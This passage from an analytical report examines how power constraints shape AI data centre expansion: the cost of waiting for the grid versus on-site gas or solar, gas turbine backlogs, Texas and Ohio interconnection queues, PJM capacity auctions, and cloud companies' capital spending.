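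Further growth at that pace would need many more power stations. If a company applied today to connect a new one to the grid, it would open around the end of 2031 at the recent median speed. However, other stations are already in the queue, and data centre developers can build their own. The grid is therefore unlikely to stop AI companies from expanding before 2030, but it could prevent compute from growing 2.6-fold a year in the last year or two of the decade.

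## On-site power and the price of speed

A developer that cannot wait years for the grid can generate its own electricity, either permanently or until the connection is ready. By October 2026 American developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at data centres, with over 115 GW of capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Electricity from these plants usually costs more than grid power, but developers accept this because idle chips would cost them even more.

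### What a delay costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, weigh the two costs for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. They value each chip at its rental price, $2.40 per GPU-hour. (A GPU is the type of AI chip Nvidia makes.) A year's use of all the chips is then worth:

100,000 × $2.40 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.1 billion

The site needs at most about 131 MW. In West Texas, Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar panels and batteries could supply it for $0.27 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while industrial customers in the cheaper parts of Texas pay the grid about $0.06. If the site drew 131 MW all year, the difference of $0.21 would cost:

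131,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.21 ≈ $240 million

The actual cost is below $240 million because the computers use about 14% less power on average than at their maximum. Even at the full $240 million, a year of expensive electricity costs only as much as leaving the chips idle for six weeks.

The gap narrows over the life of the site, because the delay happens once while the extra electricity cost recurs every year. Over 25 years, at a 7% discount rate, the extra cost has a present value of about $2.9 billion on opening day, or almost a year and a half of rent. So if the company will use the expensive supply permanently, that supply should be ready at least that much sooner than the grid connection. A company that needs it for only three years, until the grid connection is ready, would pay about $0.7 billion extra, which a much shorter head start could justify.

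### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

The largest gas turbines usually go into combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. These plants use little fuel for the power they produce, but Enverus, an energy data company, says they can take up to 80 months to start operating. Small turbines, gas engines and fuel cells typically take 18 to 24 months. Some small turbines, called aeroderivatives, are adapted jet engines. Gas engines have pistons, like car engines, and fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

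| Option | Typical time to first power | Cost of electricity | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | Up to 80 months | Lowest of the gas options at large sites | Turbine queue, pipeline, air permit |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months | $0.25–0.30 per kWh for a 10–20 MW site | Noise, emissions, high fuel use |
| Gas engines | 18–24 months | Usually above combined-cycle | Emissions, upkeep of many units |
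| Fuel cells | 18–24 months | Usually above combined-cycle | Pipeline, high purchase price |
| Solar with batteries | About 24 months | $0.21 per kWh at a dry site in Colorado, $0.61 at a foggy one in California | Land, long cloudy spells |

The costs in dollars and the time for solar come from Newkirk and colleagues.

Companies have already used small on-site generators to open data centres early. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage to expect a wait of many years for a grid connection, so the company trucked in eight turbines. They have supplied all of the data centre's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The same report used satellite images to find nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* says OpenAI's Abilene campus was due to get ten turbines with a combined capacity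 of 361 MW. Other developers have bought truck-mounted generators and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*.

Scott Strazik, chief executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova, calls small units "bridges" that customers buy even though the units are less efficient. S&P Global (2025) reports that GE Vernova expects them to become backup power later. In the same month, the investment firm Brookfield said it would spend $5 billion to install Bloom Energy's fuel cells at AI data centres.

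An off-grid plant also needs spare generators, because it has no grid power to draw on when one fails. Enverus expects new industrial sites, mostly data centres, to need 31.6 GW of on-site generation by 2030 to meet 25.5 GW of demand, a margin of about 24%. The plant must also absorb the rapid swings in power use during training. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that passing all the computers' power through equipment that smooths it would raise the cost of electricity by about 6%.

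On-site power avoids the grid queue but faces other delays. Gas plants need a pipeline and an air permit, and SemiAnalysis reports that permit delays forced Nebius in New Jersey and Oracle in New Mexico to switch to fuel cells. It also reports labour shortages and growing talk of unreliable equipment. Permitting varies by state. When xAI could not get power quickly enough in Tennessee, it built a gigawatt-scale plant across the border in Mississippi, according to SemiAnalysis. xAI had run some of its Memphis turbines without permits, and the legal disputes over them continue.

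### The queue for gas turbines

Orders for large turbines are still growing faster than output. In August, Jaffe (2026) put the order books of the three biggest makers at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi, which counts only its large turbines. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova shipped 5 GW in the third quarter and signed contracts for 11 GW, which raised its total to 122 GW. A year earlier, the company had expected that total to reach about 70 GW by December 2025, according to Utility Dive.

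At 5 GW a quarter, GE Vernova would need about six years to deliver the 122 GW in its order book. It plans to raise output from 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). At those rates, it would clear the order book around the middle of 2031. The company is already selling delivery slots for 2032. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy's waiting times are three years or more.

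Some of this demand may disappear. In July, GE Vernova (2026) told investors that 63 of its 116 GW were slot reservations, for which customers have paid a deposit but not placed a firm order. SemiAnalysis sees a resale market emerging for turbines ordered for projects that later failed. But AI is not the only source of demand. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, and the other 20% are buying for data centres, though the company does not say how many gigawatts each group has ordered.

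GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. The high prices are drawing in more supply. Mitsubishi plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*), and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy still told analysts in November that high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), though a turbine maker gains if customers believe this and order early.

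S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines to be installed worldwide each year. American data centre developers alone have announced 115 GW, so many of their plans will have to wait, shrink or use engines and fuel cells. The shortage also makes a reserved turbine slot valuable, but the slot gives its owner only a head start as long as rivals can get smaller units within two years.

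### How Newkirk and colleagues put a price on speed

To weigh cheap power that arrives late against expensive power that arrives early, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing lost during the wait to the cost of the electricity. They then compare four ways of powering the same data centre at 4,317 locations across the continental United States.

| Design | Time to power | Basis for the cost of electricity |
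|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, depending on the region | Industrial electricity prices, without the cost of grid upgrades |
| Off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup | 4 years, or 3 in a faster case | The cheapest workable plant from a list of 16 turbine models |
| Off-grid solar and batteries, alternating current (AC) | 2 years | Panels, batteries and inverters |
| Off-grid solar and batteries, direct current (DC) | 2 years | Panels and batteries, without inverters |

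The gas plant takes four years because the turbines take 36 months to arrive, and about 12 months of construction cannot start without them. The two solar designs differ only in how they distribute electricity. Panels and batteries produce direct current and chips run on it, but ordinary buildings distribute alternating current, so an AC design has to convert the power to AC and back. The DC design avoids the inverters and the energy lost in conversion, which cuts the cost of electricity by an average of 18%, or about $0.09 per kWh. In West Texas, the DC design's electricity costs $0.27 per kWh instead of $0.33.

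For each location, Newkirk and colleagues simulate the weather, cooling and power use hour by hour. They find the cheapest version of each design that can run the whole site for at least 99% of the year. The cost of solar depends mainly on the worst five days of weather, because the batteries and panels must power the site through them. Two places with the same annual sunshine can therefore differ threefold in cost, as the Colorado and California sites in the first table do.

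The value of lost compute (VLC) in year t is the number of idle GPU-hours multiplied by the rental price:

VLC(t) = idle GPU-hours(t) × $2.40

The speed-adjusted cost of energy adds this to capital costs (K) and operating costs (O), then divides by the energy delivered (E). Both sums discount later years at a rate r of 7%:

speed-adjusted cost = Σ [K(t) + O(t) + VLC(t)] / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5) ÷ Σ E(t) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)

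The extra half year counts each year's costs and energy at the middle of that year. The calculation covers 27 years, with two years to build a solar plant and 25 to use it.

The next table applies the formula to the West Texas example, treating the 131 MW as constant.

| Power source | Wait | Electricity ($ per kWh) | Lost compute ($ per kWh) | Speed-adjusted cost ($ per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
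| DC solar | 2 years | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Grid | 3 years | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Grid | 4 years | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Grid | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

Each additional year of waiting for grid power adds about $0.20 per kWh to its cost, as much as the price difference between solar and the grid. Including the cost of waiting, grid power is slightly cheaper than solar if the wait is three years, but clearly more expensive if it is longer.

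The grid is usually the cheapest of the four designs before the adjustment, but after it DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid is cheapest where electricity is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia, or where sunshine is poor and the wait is short, as in Maine. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, because places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid electricity too. If the gas plant takes three years instead of four, DC solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

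Newkirk and colleagues also calculate how much a GPU-hour must be worth for DC solar to beat the grid. The median across locations is $1.61. It is below $1 in the sunniest places and above $4 in some cloudy ones.

### How far to trust the 85%

Newkirk and colleagues treat $2.40 as a minimum value, since a company that cannot earn that much from a chip could rent it to someone else. That is reasonable for a company that already has chips in a warehouse, but one that has not bought them loses less, because it can postpone the purchase along with the building.

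Servers and networking for this site's 106 MW of IT power would cost about $2.8 billion at the $26 billion per gigawatt used earlier. If they last four years, postponing the purchase saves about $0.8 billion for each year of delay, including interest. This reduces the loss from $2.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or $1.47 per GPU-hour. That is below the $1.61 median, so the grid would beat DC solar in slightly more than half of locations. The company would also get newer chips by waiting.

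It may be able to avoid even that loss by installing the chips at another site. If chips are scarcer than power, as the evidence for 2026 suggests, an extra powered hall adds little compute unless its owner has already secured chips to fill it. The full rent remains a fair measure for a company that has chips on order and whose other halls are all full.

Future rents are uncertain too. The formula keeps the rent at $2.40 throughout the wait, but a fall of a third would bring it to the median break-even. However, a site that opens in three years would probably contain newer chips that do more work per watt, so the value of its power may fall less than the rent of an H100.

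The formula also counts part of the delay twice. It adds the cost of a late site's idle hours, then divides the total by less energy, because the calculation ends in the same year for every design. Comparing total discounted costs would avoid this. In the West Texas example, DC solar would then cost less only if the grid took about 18 months longer, instead of 13.

The waiting times are approximate. Newkirk and colleagues lacked better data on large customers, so they used the median time for new power stations to connect to the grid. That is three years for Georgia, but Song and colleagues estimate five for Atlanta, which would remove much of the grid's advantage there. Their estimate for Virginia is longer than any wait in the model, while their estimate for Dallas would strengthen the case for grid power.

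The comparison also makes the grid look too cheap by leaving out the cost of upgrades, and too slow by leaving out flexible connections. The second omission matters especially for a site whose batteries can take over at peak hours without interrupting the computers. Canary Media's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers' first choice* covers a report from Georgetown and Duke researchers on the advantages of batteries.

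These objections weaken the central finding, but a year's delay can still easily outweigh a large difference in electricity prices. The 85% figure is much less reliable. It also gives a sunny desert with no data centres the same weight as northern Virginia, because it counts points on a map regardless of whether companies want to build there.

### Why companies are building gas plants instead

Developers are mostly choosing gas, which makes up nearly 75% of planned on-site power at American data centres, according to a Cleanview analysis reported in Marcellus Drilling News' *Nearly 75% of Planned On-Site Power at U.S. Data Centers is Natgas*. Enverus expects gas to provide 29.6 of the 31.6 GW of on-site generation needed by 2030, or 94%.

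Much of the gap arises because Newkirk and colleagues model only gas turbines, with a wait of three or four years, and leave gas engines and fuel cells to future research. If Enverus is right that engines and fuel cells take 18 to 24 months, they arrive at least as soon as solar. By the same calculation as in the table, opening six months earlier is worth about $0.09 per kWh, so power from an engine plant ready in 18 months could cost $0.36 per kWh and still match DC solar in West Texas.

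Size also favours gas. The cost per kWh falls as gas plants get larger, but it hardly falls for solar plants. At one location in eastern Colorado, before any adjustment for speed, gas costs the same as DC solar for a site of about 30 MW and less for larger sites. The modelled site needs 131 MW, and the largest campuses need a gigawatt or more.

Solar power also needs a lot of land. Even in a sunny place, panels produce only about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a site that uses 1 GW around the clock needs at least 4 GW of panels. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, that is nearly 17,000 acres, or 67 square kilometres, before any allowance for cloudy weeks. The land is cheap compared with the rest of the project, but assembling that much in one place could take longer than the two years in the model.

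DC distribution is also unproven at this scale. Some of the safety equipment is not yet on the market, and most electricians specialise in AC. A developer that built an AC solar plant instead would lose the 18% saving.

Gas units are also easier to use as a bridge, because a company can rent turbines, or sell them once the grid connection arrives, and then stop paying for fuel. Almost all the cost of a solar plant comes at the start, so it makes most sense for a company that will use it for decades. Musfika Mishi, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, warned in Newsroom America's report that some gas plants meant as bridges could stay in use for a long time. Few of them will use efficient combined-cycle turbines, so they will probably emit more than other gas plants.

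Data centres increase demand for solar mostly through the grid. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power in the United States, with data centre demand and tax credits driving growth in solar, wind and storage.

Most of the announced gas capacity is still only planned. Cleanview counted 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction out of the 115 GW that American developers had announced by October. BloombergNEF's worldwide count of proposals rose from 114 GW in March (Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)) to 181 GW in November, faster than developers could build. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the total is not a forecast.

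The capacity that has been built came online quickly, though. Cleanview had expected about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026, and the total passed that at least two months early. At Enverus's ratio of generators to demand, the 15.8 GW under construction could supply nearly 13 GW of data centres. If developers finish that capacity in time, it could meet more than a third of the growth in US data centre demand that Goldman Sachs forecasts between 2025 and 2027.

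Solar would become more attractive if small gas units also sold out. Newkirk and colleagues expect rental turbines and spare grid capacity to run out eventually if the expansion continues. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026. If the wait for engines and small turbines grew from two years to three, their speed-adjusted cost would rise by almost $0.20 per kWh, which would make DC solar cheaper at many sunny sites with enough land.

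## What utilities and power markets reveal

Developers have to arrange power years before a data centre opens, so the records of utilities and grid operators provide some of the earliest evidence of where AI companies will expand. But those records also include hundreds of gigawatts of projects that nobody will build. The money a developer has paid, or would lose by withdrawing, is much better evidence than the amount of power it has requested.

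### Why cheap requests are weak evidence

A request for grid power is evidence of a real project only if a developer without one would be unlikely to make it. In Texas, a company can enter the queue just by filling out an information form (Cobler, 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*). Developers keep taking places in the queue as long as the chance to use a place is worth more than the place costs, according to a former Texas utility commissioner in Columbus Free Press' *Only a fraction of proposed data centers will get built*.

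Suppose a place in the queue is worth $20 million to a developer that finds a tenant, and the developer has a 2% chance of finding one. The place is then worth $400,000 on average, so the developer would still pay a $100,000 fee for it but would not put down a $50 million deposit that it would lose by withdrawing.

How much a deposit reveals depends on how much more likely real projects are to pay it than speculative ones. In a hypothetical example, a utility has 100 requests, of which 20 are real. Half of the real projects and 5% of the speculative ones post collateral (money or a bank guarantee that the utility can keep if the developer backs out), so real projects are ten times as likely to post it.

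| | Real | Speculative | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| With collateral | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Without collateral | 10 | 76 | 12% |

In general, if a share p of requests is real and real projects are k times likelier to post collateral, the share of real projects among those that post it is:

p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

With p = 20% and k = 10, this is 2 ÷ 2.8, or 71%. If real projects were only twice as likely as other projects to post collateral, the figure would be 33%. To reach 95%, they would have to be 76 times as likely. The result also depends on the starting share, p. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, estimates that only 10–20% of proposed data centres will get past permitting. At 10%, with k still at 10, collateral would raise the probability that a project is real to just 53%.

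The table ranks the common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Cost to a developer with no real project | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queue request | Paperwork | Whether the developer has a site, a tenant or money |
| Letter of intent | Little, since it seldom binds either side | Whether the developer will sign a contract |
| Paid study | Up to about $100,000 | Whether the developer is studying other sites for the same project |
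| Service agreement with collateral and minimum payments | Tens of millions of dollars, then payments for years | When the site will open, and whether the customer will stay solvent |
| Metered load | A working site that draws the power | Whose computers they are and what they are doing |

### The Texas queue

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking about 239 GW of requests from large loads in December 2025, according to the law firm Seyfarth. By March 2026 the total was about 410 GW, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. ERCOT's record demand is 85.5 GW.

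Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the April total by stage.

| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| ERCOT reviewing the studies | 93.7 | 21% |
| Studies meet the requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

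ERCOT received 225 requests between January and mid-November 2025, compared with 152 in the previous three years combined, so most of these developers have not had time to build anything. The 1.3% in operation therefore does not show that the rest is speculative. The operating figure is also uncertain. LLI Radar gives 3.9 GW for March, and 2 GW is a lot to switch on in a month, so ERCOT may have changed how it measures operating load.

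James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, told investors in November that speculating developers had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas, as Howland (2026) reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. Vistra sells electricity and would gain if investors expected high demand, so Burke had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### What Senate Bill 6 has filtered out

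Senate Bill 6 directed Texas regulators to set financial requirements for large loads so that other customers would not pay for unused power lines, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). *Texas AI Buildout*, by the newsletter writer computeheatrate, lists a $100,000 screening fee, proof that the developer controls the site, and $50 million in security for a 1 GW campus.

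The queue kept growing after the law passed, which computeheatrate takes as a sign of strong demand. That is weak evidence, because the $100,000 fee is less than 0.001% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. Most of the capacity in the queue also had no study in April, so many developers had probably not paid for one.

ERCOT has since sorted the requests for Batch Zero, its first group study. To qualify, a project needed an existing study and had to submit a technical model of its equipment by 10 July. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, puts about 205 GW in the eligible group. Another 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 20 GW had a study but no model.

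About 225 GW therefore had a qualifying study in July, whereas developers had submitted studies for only 125 GW by April. The two figures may define a study differently, but many developers apparently obtained studies once entry required one. That probably made a study weaker evidence that a project is real.

The eligible amount, 205 GW, is still 2.4 times the record peak. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect the United States to add 62.2 GW of data centres in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas. Batch Zero allocates power for 2028 to 2032. If Texas added about 18 GW in each of those five years, it would use less than half of the eligible amount.

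computeheatrate describes the $50 million as due before any study begins, but ERCOT (2026) planned to tell Batch Zero developers in spring 2027 how much power they would get and to require their security only in June. Until then, developers can hold a place cheaply and wait to see how much power they are offered. The share of eligible projects that post security will be a far better measure of developers' commitment in Texas than the size of the queue.

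ERCOT issued provisional classifications on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). ERCOT has not yet published the results of the audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT hoped to finish the audit this month, and the target date is 10 December.

### AEP Ohio's study fee

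In July 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began charging a small fee, $10,000 to $100,000, to study a large-load proposal. The utility said the fee cut its forecast of large loads from 30 GW to 13 GW, Utility Dive reports. If every real project paid the fee, at most 43% of the original 30 GW was real.

The 13 GW that remained may be too high too. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks the utility is still inflating its forecast. The association's members have a reason to want a lower forecast, because they could end up paying for lines that data centres don't use. But their objection is plausible, because a developer hoping to attract a tenant could easily afford $100,000.

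Ohio's forecast fell while the Texas queue grew mainly because AEP Ohio's 13 GW excludes developers who would not pay for a study, while the Texas total includes them. If the April total for Texas excluded requests without a study, it would fall by 72%, a larger drop than Ohio's.

### Contracts with minimum payments

A utility learns more from a contract that the customer must pay for whether or not it uses the power. From January 2027, Dominion Energy, which serves most of northern Virginia's data centres, will require new customers above 25 MW to sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generation capacity. A data centre that contracts for 1 GW but uses only 200 MW will therefore pay for 850 MW of transmission and distribution and 600 MW of generation.

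Such terms deter even rich speculators. OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion for a gigawatt of computing in 2025, so $50 million would cover about a day and a half. A large AI company that needs one site could therefore afford to post security at five and choose later, but it would owe minimum payments on the four contracts it didn't want. Scott Engstrom of GridX, a utility software company, gives $100 million a year as an example of such a payment. At that rate, four 14-year contracts would cost $5.6 billion.

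However, a minimum payment is only as reliable as the company that owes it. A subsidiary with few assets can sign a contract and then go bankrupt, so a utility also needs collateral or a guarantee from the parent company. Engstrom is comfortable with Google, Meta or Amazon as a customer, but warns that others may lose their funding.

Contract terms like these are becoming common. By March 2026, 20 states had approved at least one special tariff for large loads and nine more were considering one, according to Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026).

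### What utilities disclose

Utilities regularly tell investors how much large load they expect, but their figures cover different stages.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Texas | 41 GW | Contracts through 2030 that comply with Senate Bill 6 | First quarter of 2026 |
| CenterPoint, Houston's utility | 14 GW | Requests likely to qualify for Batch Zero | July 2026 |
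| Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for investor-owned utilities | At least 39 GW | More than 80 projects that members are working to connect, including factories | March 2026 |

AEP Texas alone reports more than the trade group's minimum for the whole country, so the two must be counting different things. CenterPoint expects its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029, mostly because of data centres (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). But a project that qualifies for Batch Zero may not have signed a contract.

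The AEP Texas figure is the strongest of the three, because customers had to show that they had money and a site, pay for construction up front, and disclose any overlapping requests. It still looks high. Data centres, including cryptocurrency miners, make up 88% of it, or 36 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about that much for the whole state over two years at the 2028 pace, and AEP Texas serves only part of the state. Its parent company also cautions that the timing depends on available resources. Many of these customers will probably start late or use less power than they signed for.

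### How PJM's capacity auction sets its price

In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power stations to be available in a future year. It forecasts that year's highest demand, partly from what utilities report about new data centres, and adds a reserve to set a supply target. It then draws a demand curve, which sets a higher price the further supply falls below that target.

Power plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they would accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first until supply meets the demand curve, and pays every accepted plant the price at that point. The American Public Power Association explains that PJM counts only the output it expects from each plant when the grid is under most strain. If a 500 MW plant counts as 400 MW, a price of $325 per megawatt-day earns it about $47 million a year.

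PJM's most recent capacity auction, in July 2026, covered the year from June 2028. PJM secured 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt-day, or about $16.4 billion for the year (PJM, 2026). This was 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | None |
| 2025 | $269.92 | None |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 0.2 GW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 6.6 GW |
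| 2028 | $325.00 | 6.8 GW |

### What the price cap hides

The last three prices all hit a cap that PJM agreed with the region's governors, so they no longer show how scarce capacity is. Analysts estimated that the price for the year starting in June 2026 would have been nearly $389 without the cap. That would have added $3.2 billion, or 20%, to the total cost, according to Utility Dive. For the following year, Particle.news' *PJM Capacity Prices Hit Cap Again as Auction Misses Reliability Target* puts PJM's estimate at close to $530. The uncapped price would therefore have risen by more than a third between the two auctions, while the actual price rose by 1.3%.

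In July 2026 the price fell 2.5% because the cap was lower, even though the shortage had grown. While the cap applies, the shortfall indicates scarcity better than the price does.

High prices have attracted little new supply so far. The July auction drew about 525 MW of new capacity, down from 774 MW in the previous one, according to Utility Dive. This is partly because the auction took place less than two years before the capacity was due, and a new power station usually waits much longer than that for a grid connection. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* says that faster approvals cannot remove the time needed for permits and construction, but it also raises concerns about keeping the cap.

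### How much of the cost comes from data centres

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres. It puts their share of the last four auctions' cost at $29.4 billion, or 46%, Utility Dive reports. Other customers bear much of this cost, because extra demand raises the price of all capacity, including what households use. Some customers don't pay the auction price, though, because their utilities own power stations or buy capacity under separate contracts.

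According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for sites that had not been built yet.

The auction price is weak evidence that the data centres will be built, because PJM uses utilities' forecasts to set the demand curve, and a forecast full of speculative projects would raise the price too. Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge* reports that the monitor itself said such uncertain forecasts raise questions about what the auction results mean. The offers from power stations are better evidence because they show how little new capacity their owners are ready to commit.

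Capacity prices also do little to discourage AI companies. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs about $119 million a year, and at $530 it would cost $193 million. Both are below 2% of the $13 billion a year that OpenAI paid per gigawatt of computing, so an AI company could easily afford a price that hurts households and factories.

### Forward prices and long-term power contracts

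Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, according to Utility Dive. That total is what customers have already paid. Forward prices, at which traders agree today to buy or sell electricity for delivery in a later month or year, are a better guide to whether traders expect a shortage to last. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate than a developer filling out a queue form.

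Fuel costs complicate the comparison. Suppose electricity for 2029 trades at $60 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant would burn $35 of gas to produce it, leaving a margin of $25. If the electricity price and the gas cost both rise by $10, the margin stays the same, so the higher electricity price doesn't indicate that power stations have become scarcer. A wider margin would suggest scarcity. Electricity is also thinly traded for delivery more than a few years ahead, when many of the planned data centres would open.

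In a long-term power contract, a company agrees to buy electricity from a particular plant, often for ten years or more. The buyer can usually resell the electricity, which limits its losses if it doesn't need the power. If a company agrees to pay $60 per megawatt-hour for a constant 1 GW and the market price falls to $40, reselling all of it would lose about $175 million a year, a third of the $526 million it pays. If the market price rises above $60, the company can resell the electricity at a profit even if it never builds a data centre.

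A minimum payment for a substation at a particular site is therefore stronger evidence, because a substation is hard to resell. Many long-term contracts are also purely financial, so the buyer never takes delivery of the electricity. A technology company may sign one with a distant wind farm to meet a climate target, even if its planned data centre has no grid connection.

### Who pays if the data centres do not come

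A utility that builds for a data centre can be left with a stranded investment, meaning equipment it no longer needs but still has to pay for. In a simplified case without interest, a utility spends $1 billion on equipment and recovers it evenly over 40 years, or $25 million a year. A customer on a 14-year contract that pays only the 85% minimum would cover about $300 million. If the customer then left and nobody replaced it, the utility's shareholders or its remaining customers would have to pay the other $700 million.

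A large customer can be hard to replace. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that little else could use a connection of several hundred megawatts. But where demand is growing quickly, another data centre might want the connection.

Estimates of future demand differ widely. According to Egan, the consultancy Grid Strategies thought data centre growth was unlikely to require much more than 65 GW through 2030, which would make official forecasts about 40% too high. SemiAnalysis expects almost that much in 2028 alone. Rives and Dlin (2026) report a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that data centres' annual electricity use in 2030 could vary by 322 terawatt-hours. That equals about 37 GW of continuous demand, more than all US data centres drew in 2025.

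The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated in November 2026 that 191 GW of planned data centres faced new risk after the midterm elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so it probably includes many projects that would have failed anyway. The estimate also measures planned capacity rather than stranded investment, and little is stranded if a developer cancels before the utility has ordered equipment.

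Barkin and colleagues put the political risk much lower. Just before the elections, they estimated that about 30 GW of the capacity due in 2028 would be in states with a pause if every candidate who proposed one won. Only some of it would be late, depending on which permits each project still needed. Texas froze environmental permits on 21 September, and they considered a long freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. The freeze also affects on-site power, so developers cannot avoid it by leaving the grid. By contrast, about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest states was already under construction. If demand fell suddenly, utilities would be more exposed on those sites than on the 2028 projects, because utilities have probably already spent money there.

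### What power data cannot show

Utility data rarely identify the AI company that will use the power. ERCOT publishes only totals, and the customer named in a contract is often a subsidiary or a developer. For example, a contract in Vantage's name for the Shackelford campus would not identify Oracle or OpenAI. Utilities and local officials often sign confidentiality agreements, though Amazon and Google have begun to drop theirs. Through Abbott's audit, the state is asking developers to disclose who owns each project, which suggests that it did not always know.

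Grid connection records can omit on-site power. According to ERCOT, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside its connection process. A campus that generates part of its own power may request only the rest from the grid, so the queue can understate how much power real projects will use, even though it overstates total demand.

The missing amount could be large. Rives and Dlin report that about 55 GW of on-site capacity was in the early stages of construction across North America in July 2026. In October, Cleanview counted only 15.8 GW of gas plants under construction at American data centres. The 55 GW figure, from S&P, covers more countries and types of power, but it probably also uses a looser definition of construction.

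High prices are similarly limited, because they show that a region is short of power but not who has already secured it. In PJM, a company that arranged its connection in 2023 faces the same capacity price as one that applied last month, although the first may get power years earlier.

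## What borrowing costs and chip rental prices reveal

Power records rarely identify the AI company behind a data centre, but financial accounts and bond prices are tied to named companies. The accounts show how much of the expansion each company can fund itself, and the bond prices show the terms on which others will lend it the rest. Chip rental prices measure how scarce finished compute is.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

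Until 2026 the largest cloud companies paid for their data centres mostly from operating cash flow, the cash a business takes in from customers after paying its running costs. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and free cash flow is the operating cash flow that remains after capex.

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle since early 2023. The companies' combined operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and their capex 70%. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moved the estimated date by up to a quarter either way.

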